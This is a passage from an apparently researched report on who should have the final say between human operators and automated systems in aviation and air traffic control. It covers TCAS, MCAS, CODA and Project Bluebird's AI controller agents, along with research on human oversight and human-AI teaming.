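An operator's power to override a system does not oblige them to use it. Article 14 requires that a person be able to reject the system's output, whereas the rule on resolution advisories forbids pilots to reject one unless following it would endanger the aircraft. TCAS follows fixed procedures and is not the kind of system that the Act's drafters had in mind, but the designers of a future AI system for collision avoidance would have to reconcile the two rules. They could argue that oversight should suit the context, and that giving pilots a free choice in the last half-minute would make oversight less effective.

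The US Department of Defense takes another approach to autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must stay within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended, and stop or ask for further input if it can't, but a person doesn't have to approve each attack. Some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as those that intercept sudden or massed attacks on a crewed ship, are exempt from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need. This is partly because, as with TCAS, a person cannot decide each case in time.

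### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control came out of a debate about weapons, in which campaigners and diplomats wanted a stronger standard than "appropriate" judgement. It is meant to keep people morally responsible for what a machine does even when nobody is operating it directly. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) builds on two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018.

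The tracking condition requires the machine to respond to people's reasons and intentions. MCAS failed it when it pushed the nose down while the pilots were trying to climb. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can and cannot do, be able to act, and accept their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The Lion Air pilots could not meet this condition for MCAS because it was not in their manual.

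The person who satisfies the tracing condition does not have to be the operator. Calvert distinguishes proximal control, by those close to the machine's operation, from distal control, by designers, regulators and society. An engineer who limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser exercises distal control over every later flight. Similarly, requiring a pilot to obey TCAS does not necessarily remove meaningful human control, because people decided in advance, with time to think, that the advisory should prevail.

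Calvert drew nine operational principles from research on weapons, automated driving, healthcare and related ideas. The accidents show what most of these principles would mean in practice.

| Principle | What it requires | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Distal and proximal control | Include designers and regulators as well as operators | The limits on MCAS, set long before any flight |
| Tracing | Have people who understand the system and can act | Pilots who know that MCAS exists |
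| Tracking | Make the system respond to human reasons | A function that does not undo the pilots' corrections |
| Integrated system | Examine all the parts and how they interact | Controllers and TCAS giving orders to the same crew |
| Design and evaluation | Apply the idea before and after deployment | The review of MCAS after the crashes |
| Updating | Improve machines and people as experience grows | Revised software and pilot training |
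| Broad involvement | Consult everyone with relevant knowledge or interests | Pilots, controllers and maintenance staff |
| Joint control | Make the roles of person and machine explicit | The written rule on resolution advisories |
| Redundancy | Provide safeguards in case something fails | A second angle-of-attack sensor |

Calvert added redundancy to the theory. The nine principles come from a synthesis of existing work, not from a test on working systems. They are useful for exposing gaps, but they don't rank the parties when two of them disagree, so a design could satisfy all nine and still leave a crew unsure whether to obey the controller or the machine.

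Some writers on weapons have come closer to an answer by making the type of human control depend on circumstances. Calvert reports a proposal by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini with three kinds of policy: a person confines the system to a set area of operation, a person controls every critical event, or a person monitors the system and intervenes when necessary. If-then rules determine which policy applies, based on the mission, the place and how the system works.

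### A person's last word, or a machine's

The first argument for giving the operator the final say is that the operator may have information the system lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot with a perfect model of a person's values could make a disastrous choice if it lacked one fact the person had. The operator of the blood drone, for example, might have seen the air ambulance that was missing from the drone's map.

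Machine errors can also repeat in a way that human errors usually don't. Every 737 MAX carried the same function, so one design mistake contributed to two crashes in under five months. When software has the final say, a flaw in it can endanger a whole fleet before anyone finds it, rather than the single flight that a pilot's misjudgment would endanger.

Responsibility should not exceed authority. Operators who must answer for a decision need the right to refuse it, though this argument works only if they had a real chance to use that right.

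The strongest reason for giving the system the final say is that waiting for a person to decide can do more harm than even a faultless decision would prevent. An unconscious operator cannot decide at all, as happened over Arizona when an F-16 pilot passed out and Auto GCAS saved the aircraft.

Coordination is a separate reason to give the system the final say, and it would apply even if people reacted quickly. If the crews of two converging aircraft each chose at random whether to climb or descend, they would make the same choice half the time. A shared system can direct one to climb and the other to descend, but this works only if both comply. A pilot who departs from an advisory, even for a sensible reason, can therefore make it dangerous for the other crew to follow theirs.

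These arguments apply to different situations, so neither the operator nor the system needs to have the final say in every case. If the automation recommends turning SAS123 right and the controller prefers left, the controller should decide, because there are minutes to spare and a safe alternative. If two aircraft are half a minute from colliding, both crews should follow TCAS. Giving the machine priority is easiest to defend when that priority covers one type of action, ends when the danger does, and leaves people able to recover from a mistake.

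Someone or something still has to establish that there is an emergency. If the machine decides this itself, a false alarm gives it the authority to act on bad information. This happened with MCAS, where the same false reading triggered the function and was the basis for what it did next. Checking the trigger independently is therefore at least as important as limiting the action, and the revised MCAS does both.

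## What has been tried in air traffic control?

Machines still decide very little in air traffic control, so the question of who has the final say rarely matters there yet. Carvell and colleagues review more than five decades of research into automating controllers' decisions, none of which has led to a system in daily use. Researchers have tested several designs that hand over part of the work, and these differ mainly in what the controller gives up.

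| Design | What the system takes over | What the controller keeps |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's automated separation | Finding and resolving conflicts between aircraft | Supervision, and problems the software can't solve |
| Delft's flight-based allocation | Most decisions about some of the aircraft | The other aircraft, and conflicts between the two groups |
| CODA | Routine supporting tasks, when the controller is busy | Separation and everything else that is critical |
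| Project Bluebird | A whole sector, in simulation | Other sectors |

### One function for all aircraft

In NASA's simulations of automated separation, software looked for conflicts and worked out how to resolve them. Controllers supervised it and dealt with the problems it could not solve. Operation was largely safe at twice peak traffic, but some aircraft came closer together than the separation minimum allows.

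A person would find it very hard to check that much traffic unaided, because the number of pairs that could conflict grows faster than the number of aircraft. Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs and forty make 780, and software can keep checking all of them.

The violations are harder to judge. A loss of separation is far from a collision, but a simulation covers only a few hours of traffic, and an event that is rare in one sector soon becomes common across a control centre. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the London centre usually has between 5 and 15 groups of sectors active at a time. If each group had one violation every 100 hours, the centre would average one every ten hours with ten groups active.

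De Rooij, Borst and colleagues (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, have a different objection to dividing the work by function. A controller who has to judge a solution proposed by software may need to repeat the analysis, which can take longer than solving the problem from scratch. They compare this to an experienced controller watching a trainee's every move.

Six professional controllers also answered part of an earlier NASA questionnaire. They were willing to share or hand over many tasks, mainly routine work and long-term planning. They wanted to keep short-term tactical actions for themselves, so they would probably have been reluctant to give up the task of keeping aircraft separated.

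### Some of the aircraft

De Rooij and colleagues at Delft University of Technology instead gave the system whole flights, so that the controller and the system each managed different aircraft in the same airspace. They hoped controllers would still do every part of their job, but for fewer aircraft.

The same six controllers tried this in a simulator. They came from the Maastricht centre of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and averaged nearly 15 years of experience. Each had the same 104 flights over 95 minutes, with between 15 and 30 aircraft present at a time. Controllers at Maastricht would normally handle 20 to 25 in an area of that size.

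The system was deliberately simple. It changed the altitude of its own flights to keep them apart from one another and to bring them to the right level for leaving the area. It could not turn an aircraft or give it a shortcut.

Each approaching flight appeared on the screen in green to suggest that the controller take it, or in blue to suggest that the system take it. Controllers could ignore the suggestion, and could hand a flight to the system or take it back at any time. The suggestions followed a different rule for each controller, and nobody told them what the rule was. Two of the rules depended on how far a flight had to climb or descend, and two on which of two sectors it entered first. The last two rules each made the same suggestion for every flight.

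Most of the controllers largely ignored the suggestions. The results for three of them show how far they departed from the rules.

| | Suggested for the system | Time the system had these flights | Suggested for the controller | Time the system had these flights anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | Flights changing level by more than 2,000 feet | 83% | All others | 76% |
| Controller 2 | Flights changing level by 2,000 feet or less | 97% | All others | 66% |
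| Controller 3 | Flights in the Jever sector | 95% | Flights in the Delta sector | 46% |

Controllers preferred to judge each flight by its situation. They were more willing to delegate aircraft in level flight and wary of delegating one surrounded by flights they were handling themselves. One controller kept a slow, low-flying cargo aircraft throughout, mainly because it was close to lower airspace that Maastricht does not control. None of the rules took account of that border.

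Controllers often took a flight for a short time, gave it a shortcut or a new level, and then passed it to the system. Across all six, they had charge of flights for only 23% of the total flight time but issued 51% of the instructions. The system had charge for the rest, but much of the time nothing needed doing. This may explain why the controllers' workload ratings did not fall as the share of delegated flights rose.

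If one of the controller's flights came into conflict with one of the system's, the controller had to resolve it, because the system had no information about the controller's plans. All six controllers said they paid less attention to the system's flights, which were shown in blue, although they knew they were still responsible for them. They prevented nearly all the conflicts between their own flights and the system's in good time, but in one case the aircraft came close enough to set off the short-term conflict alert. This surprised the controller, who had not noticed the system's aircraft in "a sea of blue aircraft".

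The system could resolve mixed conflicts instead, but then it and the controller might keep reacting to each other's moves. De Rooij and colleagues would rather have the same side handle flights that are likely to interact. For the mixed conflicts that remain, an algorithm could identify the flight to change with the least disruption. They also suggest a kind of letter of agreement between the controller and the system, like those between neighbouring facilities.

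The experiment had only six participants, each following a different rule, so it can't show which rule is best. The simulation also had no wind, no radio calls and no delay before aircraft followed instructions, which made the system easier to trust. Even so, the controllers trusted it very little after ten minutes of training. They trusted it more after watching it work, and most eventually found it somewhat useful, but only one thought of working with it as teamwork.

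### Routine flights at Maastricht

Eurocontrol is developing a similar division of work for Maastricht's real traffic. De Rooij and colleagues describe its prototype, ARGOS, which would make decisions for "basic" flights, such as those that cross the area at high altitude and need little attention. Controllers would keep the "non-basic" flights, which have to change level or may interact with several other aircraft.

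Eurocontrol's stated aim is to leave routine work to the computer, not to replace controllers completely. If that lowers their workload, the same number of controllers could handle larger or busier sectors. In the long term, though, the computer might replace one of the two controllers who now work together on a sector.

Carvell and colleagues consider ARGOS the closest any system has come to automating controllers' decisions, but Eurocontrol has not yet put it into operation. ARGOS relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb, rather than recent AI methods. That probably makes its decisions easier to check, but it doesn't settle which flights are basic. A flight can be basic when it enters a sector and stop being basic when a storm forces a detour. ARGOS would then need to recognise the change early enough for a controller to take over.

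### Routine tasks, when the controller is busy

CODA, the European digital assistant that Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues describe, takes over tasks rather than aircraft. For example, it can help change a transponder code or prepare a handover to the next sector.

A task qualifies only if it has no direct effect on separation and its consequences are limited. The controller must also be able to see what the assistant is doing, interrupt it and reverse it. The same action may qualify in one situation and not in another. For example, CODA may suggest a change of speed to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to keep two aircraft apart. It also does not take over conflict detection, and any flight in a suspected conflict stays with the controller.

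CODA has three modes: Manual, Proactive-Light and Proactive-Strong. Each has what Veyrié and colleagues call an authority contract, which sets out who may start an action and who may stop it. Proactive-Light requires the controller's approval for each task, while Proactive-Strong gives the controller only a veto. These are roughly levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the controller is too busy to answer, the task stays with the controller in Proactive-Light, but the system takes it over in Proactive-Strong. In the Reduced Autonomy Workspace, the system is left with the option that breaks no rule when no one answers.

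Three ratings determine the mode: the complexity of the traffic, the number of routine tasks waiting, and the controller's need for support. Sensors estimate the last of these from signs of stress, fatigue and so on. Each rating can be low (1), medium (2) or high (3), and CODA makes one for the present and one for the near future. It then combines them:

score = weight of the present × current rating + weight of the future × predicted rating

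The weights add up to 1, and CODA uses the highest of the three scores. Suppose the weights are equal and the traffic is medium now but about to become high. The traffic score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. If Proactive-Light starts at 2 and Proactive-Strong at 2.8, CODA will offer to take tasks but won't take any without approval. To prevent rapid switching, the score has to stay above a threshold for a minimum time, and CODA uses lower thresholds for stepping back down.

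CODA can use Proactive-Strong only if it has a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. This is a sensible precaution, but the rule as written doesn't require the estimate to show any strain. Heavy traffic alone could switch CODA to Proactive-Strong even when the controller is alert and comfortable. The formula seems looser than its designers intended, because in an example from Veyrié and colleagues, CODA takes that step when traffic and task load are both high and the controller has little spare capacity.

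Three ratings, each with three possible values at two points in time, give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. The designers summarised these in a small decision tree so that CODA can give a short reason for each change, such as high predicted traffic. To check whether the changes seemed reasonable, they collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and controllers about what the assistant should do for particular combinations.

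### What controllers thought of CODA

Veyrié and colleagues report on three design workshops held between November 2023 and October 2024, with eight expert controllers, three student controllers and two engineering students in total. Only two experts attended each of the last two workshops. The paper does not report a test of whether CODA makes controllers' work easier or safer.

The controller originally had five seconds to veto a task in Proactive-Strong. The experts in the last workshop thought this much too short, and said that "10 is better, 15 even better". They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA started it, and to have about five minutes' notice of a change of mode, because a change could affect how they planned their traffic. They did not want a continuous display of their own mental state. A simple warning of fatigue would be enough, with the details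 available on request.

They also held that whether a task is critical depends on the situation. Veyrié and colleagues describe several situations in which an assistant could misjudge this. A controller may deliberately delay an instruction to keep options open or because a pilot has not yet read back the last one. CODA might treat the delayed instruction as a routine task waiting to be done. As with the helicopter crews' associate, the system can detect what the operator has not done but not the reason.

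The project tested CODA's effects separately. According to an announcement by UPM, the Technical University of Madrid, the final validation included a concept workshop, a small real-time simulation and a human-in-the-loop exercise. The announcement reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue but doesn't give their size. It also says controllers gave positive feedback on their situational awareness and the way tasks were divided. The project puts the concept at level 2 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, a long way from operational use.

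### A whole sector

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic control provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, delegates the most to AI. Its agents control every aircraft in a simulated sector, and NATS instructors examine them much as they examine trainee controllers. Carvell and colleagues adapted the exam from the five-month basic course over 15 workshops with controllers and instructors.

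The course grades trainees on six competencies, and the agents' exam covers four of them:

- Safety: keeping aircraft separated, and making sure they would stay separated even without further instructions.
- Controlling: giving suitable and timely instructions, and keeping aircraft inside the sector.
- Planning: anticipating how traffic will develop and preparing for it.
- Coordination: delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed point and level.

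The other two are communication and human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake. The agents don't need communication because they send instructions through software instead of speaking to pilots.

Agents can practise on about 30 exercises. The exam uses three unseen exercises, each lasting 30 minutes. An instructor watches each run, grades every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error may not matter, but a pattern of errors usually will. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

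This relies heavily on instructors' opinions, so Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors agree. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a standard measure where 0 means none and 1 means that everyone ranks the runs identically. That is well above chance, and the instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading people. They still disagreed enough that a borderline grade could depend on who gives it.

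### Hawk and Falcon

Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers based on interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and training materials. Falcon represents each aircraft's route as a series of points and levels, then keeps adjusting them to find a safe and efficient solution. Hawk took the exam again in August, after its developers revised its rules. The table shows which competencies the assessor judged satisfactory.

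| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon did well in coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint that every solution had to meet. Hawk had no such guarantee. In January, three of its aircraft failed to reach their exit levels, and one missed by so much that it affected two other sectors. That miss crossed a limit of jurisdiction, since controllers in those sectors would have had to deal with an aircraft they had not agreed to take. In August, all of Hawk's aircraft reached their exit levels.

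In an interview in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says the developers had to limit how far ahead one of the agents could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. He attributes that agent's failure to a lack of processing power, not to its method. Hawk, by contrast, improved when its developers changed its logic to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

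The safety grade is the most informative. According to the assessor's comments, Hawk kept aircraft separated throughout, so a test that counted only violations would have given it full marks. But the assessor found one unsafe instruction and six cases in which Hawk had not ensured separation, so the outcome depended on nothing going wrong before its next instruction. Falcon's January report contained the same complaint. NASA's software and Hawk fell short of different standards, because NASA counted violations, while the British examiners also look for situations that could have led to one.

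Some of the improvement in Hawk's other grades may be specific to the exam exercises. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three, so the second attempt probably used the same ones as the first. Hawk does not learn from the exam, but its developers had read detailed reports on what went wrong.

The exam also leaves out work that matters for an agent's limits. Hawk's coordination was satisfactory because it kept to agreements that the exercise had already set. The exam did not cover negotiating with a neighbouring sector to resolve a conflict, so Hawk would never have faced the choice between turning SAS123 left and turning it right.

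### Simulating a plan before using it

A later Bluebird agent, Mallard, addresses the weakness in safety directly. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, designed it to simulate every plan before issuing any instruction. It repeats the following cycle every few seconds:

1. It draws up an efficient plan for each aircraft in the sector, and for those due to arrive within 15 minutes.
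2. It simulates up to an hour of traffic, varying conditions such as the wind and how quickly pilots respond. It also checks what would happen if communications failed and aircraft continued for 15 minutes on their last instructions.
3. If two aircraft would come too close, it tries a standard remedy from a list based on controllers' own methods.
4. It simulates the whole sector again, in case the remedy has caused a new conflict, and continues until it finds a plan that is safe for every aircraft.
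5. It issues each instruction when the aircraft reach the right positions, not at a fixed time.

The communications check tests much the same thing as the examiners' safety grade. Mallard picks each remedy from a known list, so a controller can see which conflict an instruction is meant to resolve and why Mallard chose it.

Simulating so many possibilities takes time, so Mallard works only in airspace with predefined routes. It chooses from a few parallel lanes, whereas a controller who can turn an aircraft to any heading in steps of 5 degrees has 72 choices before considering level or speed. The outer lanes lie 3.5 nautical miles either side of the route's centre line, so they are 7 miles apart, which is more than the 5-mile minimum. The lanes alone don't provide enough separation between an aircraft in an outer lane and one on the centre line.

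So far, Kent and colleagues have only tested Mallard in simplified scenarios and discussed its behaviour with controllers. The results agreed with expert reasoning, but Mallard's safety checks depend on the accuracy of its simulation. If real pilots respond more slowly than the slowest simulated pilot, a plan that passed every check may still fail.

### From the exam to live traffic

Bluebird's partners planned to follow the exams with a live shadow trial in 2026. Karp and Iannotta write in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the agent would receive the same live information as the controllers at NATS's centre in Swanwick, but would send its instructions only to digital aircraft in a simulated copy of the airspace. Data would flow only out of the operations room, so the agent could not affect a real flight. The researchers would then compare the agent's performance with the controllers'.

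In an earlier trial using recorded traffic over London, an agent directed aircraft between 20,000 and 30,000 feet while human controllers directed those in the layer above. The controllers commented on the agent's performance, and the Turing Institute called the results "promising".

It is unclear whether the live trial has taken place. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) reports two awards for Bluebird and doesn't mention a trial, but an awards announcement is weak evidence either way. Much of the necessary equipment seems to exist, since Pepper and colleagues describe a live data feed that lets the simulation reproduce current traffic almost immediately.

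A shadow trial would test an agent on real traffic, but once the agent gives a different instruction from the human controller, the digital aircraft and the real one follow different paths. After half an hour, the agent and the controller may be dealing with different problems, which makes their performance harder to compare. In Pepper and colleagues' simulation, aircraft outside the agent's sector also follow their recorded or live paths whatever the agent does, so a trial of this kind can't show how a neighbouring controller would respond to an unusual request.

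The partners do not expect an agent to take over a sector soon. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that regulators would rightly need a very long time to approve one, and that after the trial the researchers would turn to more realistic uses, such as advising controllers. NATS's *Project Bluebird* likewise says that the agents' future role is to help and potentially advise. The project's technology already has one practical use. NATS (2026) reports that it used a platform based on the simulation to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025.

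### Planning ahead of the controller

A system can also influence traffic without instructing any aircraft. Marc Thomas of NATS told Karp and Iannotta that AI with no authority over aircraft could examine thousands of scenarios and forecast the traffic through a sector hours, days or weeks ahead.

The FAA's new AI tool is also for planning. *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026) reports that Air Space Intelligence is building the software as part of the agency's overhaul of air traffic control. TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive as soon as next week* reports that officials aimed to launch it in Washington, DC, one of the busiest areas for US air travel.

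A plan can affect how many aircraft reach a sector and when, but someone still has to choose the turn or climb that keeps two of them apart. Planning is a safer place to start automating than separation, because a person usually has time to notice a bad plan and change it. But if nobody notices that a plan will send 30 aircraft into a sector where one person can manage 20, the controller has to deal with them, whether or not the software had any authority to give instructions.

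## How well can people oversee a system that does most of the work?

CODA's veto, the Reduced Autonomy Workspace and the handover of the blood drone all rely on a person to notice a problem, understand it and respond in time. Psychologists have doubted for decades that people can do this reliably when a machine handles everything else.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. It describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. This removes the easy, routine work and leaves the operator with the rare, hard cases that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the machine and take over if it fails.

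People learn to handle the hard cases by doing the routine work. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who now only monitors may be a beginner again when the machine fails. By then, something has probably gone wrong with the process too, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.

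Knowledge also fades, because people easily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had gained their skills by running plants manually, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

An operator who takes over from an automated system also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over immediately has no time to do this.

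Monitoring an automated system is hard because experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

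Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a person can't check each of a computer's decisions as it happens, because designers use the computer to decide faster than a person can and to take more into account. The person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to approve it. The request about SAS123 avoids this problem because the controller contributes access to the neighbouring controller, which the automation doesn't have.

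The final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Much of this applies to air traffic control, but the half-hour limit may not. A controller with 20 aircraft on the screen has plenty to look at, even if software is keeping them apart. The limit is more relevant to a quiet night shift.

### The automation conundrum

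*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes the automation conundrum. As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators' situation awareness declines, and they are less likely to be able to take over when they need to. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

An invented example shows how much this could matter.

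| System | Failures in 10,000 hours | Share the operator recovers | Failures nobody recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Five times as reliable, operator equally ready | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Five times as reliable, operator less ready | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Ten times as reliable, operator less ready | 10 | 40% | 6 |

A designer who assumes that operators will stay as ready as before expects 2 unrecovered failures from the second system. If the operators' readiness falls to 40%, there will be 12, more than before the improvement. The last system is safer than the original even with the less ready operator, so better automation can still improve safety despite the conundrum, but designers can't work out the benefit from the machine's reliability alone.

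### Taking over in practice

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this in a simulated air traffic control task. Participants had either more or less automated help with conflicts between aircraft. Sometimes the automation failed to resolve a conflict, and participants had to prevent it themselves. Those with less automation did so faster, as the conundrum predicts.

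Most research on takeovers is about cars. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the start of manual driving. The car has to give at least this much warning.

Some cars give drivers much less warning than they need to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in situations their automation could not handle. When the vehicles were about to leave their lane, one gave an average of 0.56 seconds' warning and the other 0.47. Drivers take about 2.72 seconds on average to react to a request to take over. At 100 km an hour, a car travels about 75 metres in that time, but only about 14 metres in half a second. Even a warning of 2.72 seconds would be too short for many drivers, because that figure is an average.

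An operator who reacts quickly doesn't necessarily react well. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 people took over a simulated car in four emergencies, one after another, using the controls of a surgical robot. Over the four emergencies, their takeover times did not improve significantly, but their awareness scores rose and they had fewer collisions. Takeover time was unrelated to the number of collisions, while awareness was partly related to it, mainly in the last two emergencies. The sample was small, and people may have got used to the unfamiliar controls. But the result is a reason not to judge an operator's readiness by reaction time alone, as Boeing did with its three-second assumption about 737 MAX pilots.

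### Do people and machines do better together?

These experiments are about emergencies. Researchers have done much more work on whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the human-AI combination scored 2.3 points lower on average.

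| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| The same, when the person is better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI is better alone | −0.54 |

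AI usually helped people, but on average the better of the two would have done better working alone. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments tested a kind of oversight.

In one study, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. For every 100 reviews, people overturned four more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people's oversight will get worse as AI systems overtake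 them, unless people have information that the system lacks.

The pattern has held for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated analysis.

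Some of the loss may be because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the effect size (g) was +0.30, compared with −0.31 for explanations alone. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so something else could explain the difference.

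Air traffic controllers may get little feedback of this kind from their work. A controller who turns an aircraft away from a predicted conflict doesn't find out whether the prediction was right.

The averages also provide little evidence about rare disasters. A person who slightly lowers a system's accuracy on ordinary cases could still be worth having if they catch a rare error that would kill someone. Bainbridge and Endsley give reasons to doubt that people would catch such errors, but these experiments don't test this.

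Research on human-autonomy teams makes a different comparison, between teams that include a machine and teams made up only of people. O'Neill, in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, summarises a review of 76 studies in which the mixed teams tended to do worse, although more autonomous machines tended to produce better results. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, also found that mixed teams usually did worse, and describe several possible causes:

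- In a simulated emergency response, mixed teams did worst and teams made up only of AI did best.
- In a video game, people made less effort after an AI replaced one of their teammates, and the team had more coordination failures.
- In three-person drone crews, members of mixed teams volunteered less information and also asked for less.

*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) reports a similar result from a virtual-reality experiment, in which the mixed teams fell further behind as the task got harder. This is worrying for oversight because operators most need to work well with the machine when the task is hard. But most of this research took place in laboratories. O'Neill notes that the teams in the 76 studies were students brought together for simulated tasks with little at stake.

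### What controllers fear and want

In a survey reported in *Automation, teamwork, and the feared loss of safety* (2021), air traffic controllers expected more automation to make their work safer, as long as it worked properly. But they feared losing their skills and their awareness of the traffic if their job became monitoring a system and taking over when it failed.

Svensson and Rönnberg surveyed 113 Swedish air traffic controllers, with an average of 21 years' experience, in *Expected teamwork attributes between human operator and automation in air traffic control*. The controllers rated it most important that they could trust the automation and take control from it whenever they wanted. They also wanted to know the reasons for its suggestions and decisions. They cared less about being able to delegate control to it, and showed little support for automation that makes decisions without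 them or takes control from them. Many were comfortable with a system that carries out an action after they accept it.

They disagreed about monitoring. One wrote, "I will not become a monitor over the system", and another, "Just let me monitor".

On Bainbridge's argument, being able to take control at any time depends on practice. A controller who lets the system do nearly everything will keep the right to take over but gradually lose the ability to do it well.

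People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to what works best. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The same AI model was available as an adviser, as a coach that commented on their proposals, or as a delegate that traded for them. Only 19% liked the delegate best, compared with 44% for the adviser, but the groups' total gains rose significantly only with the delegate. With the adviser and coach, people often changed or ignored good proposals. The researchers chose a game that the model played better than people do, and a bad trade in it harms no one, so controllers may still be right to be cautious in their own work.

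### Teammate or tool?

Researchers disagree about whether it helps to think of such a system as a teammate. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) argue that working with an autonomous system differs from using ordinary automation, and they draw on research on human teams to identify what makes it succeed. Endsley argues in *Situation awareness and the future of automation* that teaming will be critical for most autonomous systems.

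The evidence for this view is mainly about coordination. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies and concluded that people and AI work together best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI and adjust how much they delegate as the task changes. The review did not formally assess the quality of the studies. O'Neill reports better results when people and machines depended on each other's work, and consistent improvements when they trained as a team.

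Ben Shneiderman objects that calling a machine a teammate blurs who is in control and who is to blame. Unlike a human teammate, a machine can't answer for a mistake, lose a licence or refuse an assignment. If a team shares responsibility for an accident, the machine's share therefore has to fall on a person, perhaps one who had little influence over what happened.

The research is often vague about these matters. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 86 papers and found that only 20 specified who could see the AI's output. Without that information, readers can't tell who could have caught an error. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers into five quite different types of team and question whether findings transfer between them. Even Schmutz and colleagues, who expect AI to become more of a teammate, think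 many of the "AI team members" in experiments are really tools.

The word can also affect how people see the machine. Schmutz and colleagues describe a study in which some participants believed their teammate was an AI when it was a person. These participants reported that the AI made it harder to develop a shared understanding of the task.

Supporters of calling these systems teammates have better evidence about design, though their critics are more convincing on responsibility. Designers can make a system volunteer information, behave predictably and train with its operators without calling it a teammate. With or without that label, someone still has to write down who is responsible for each decision.

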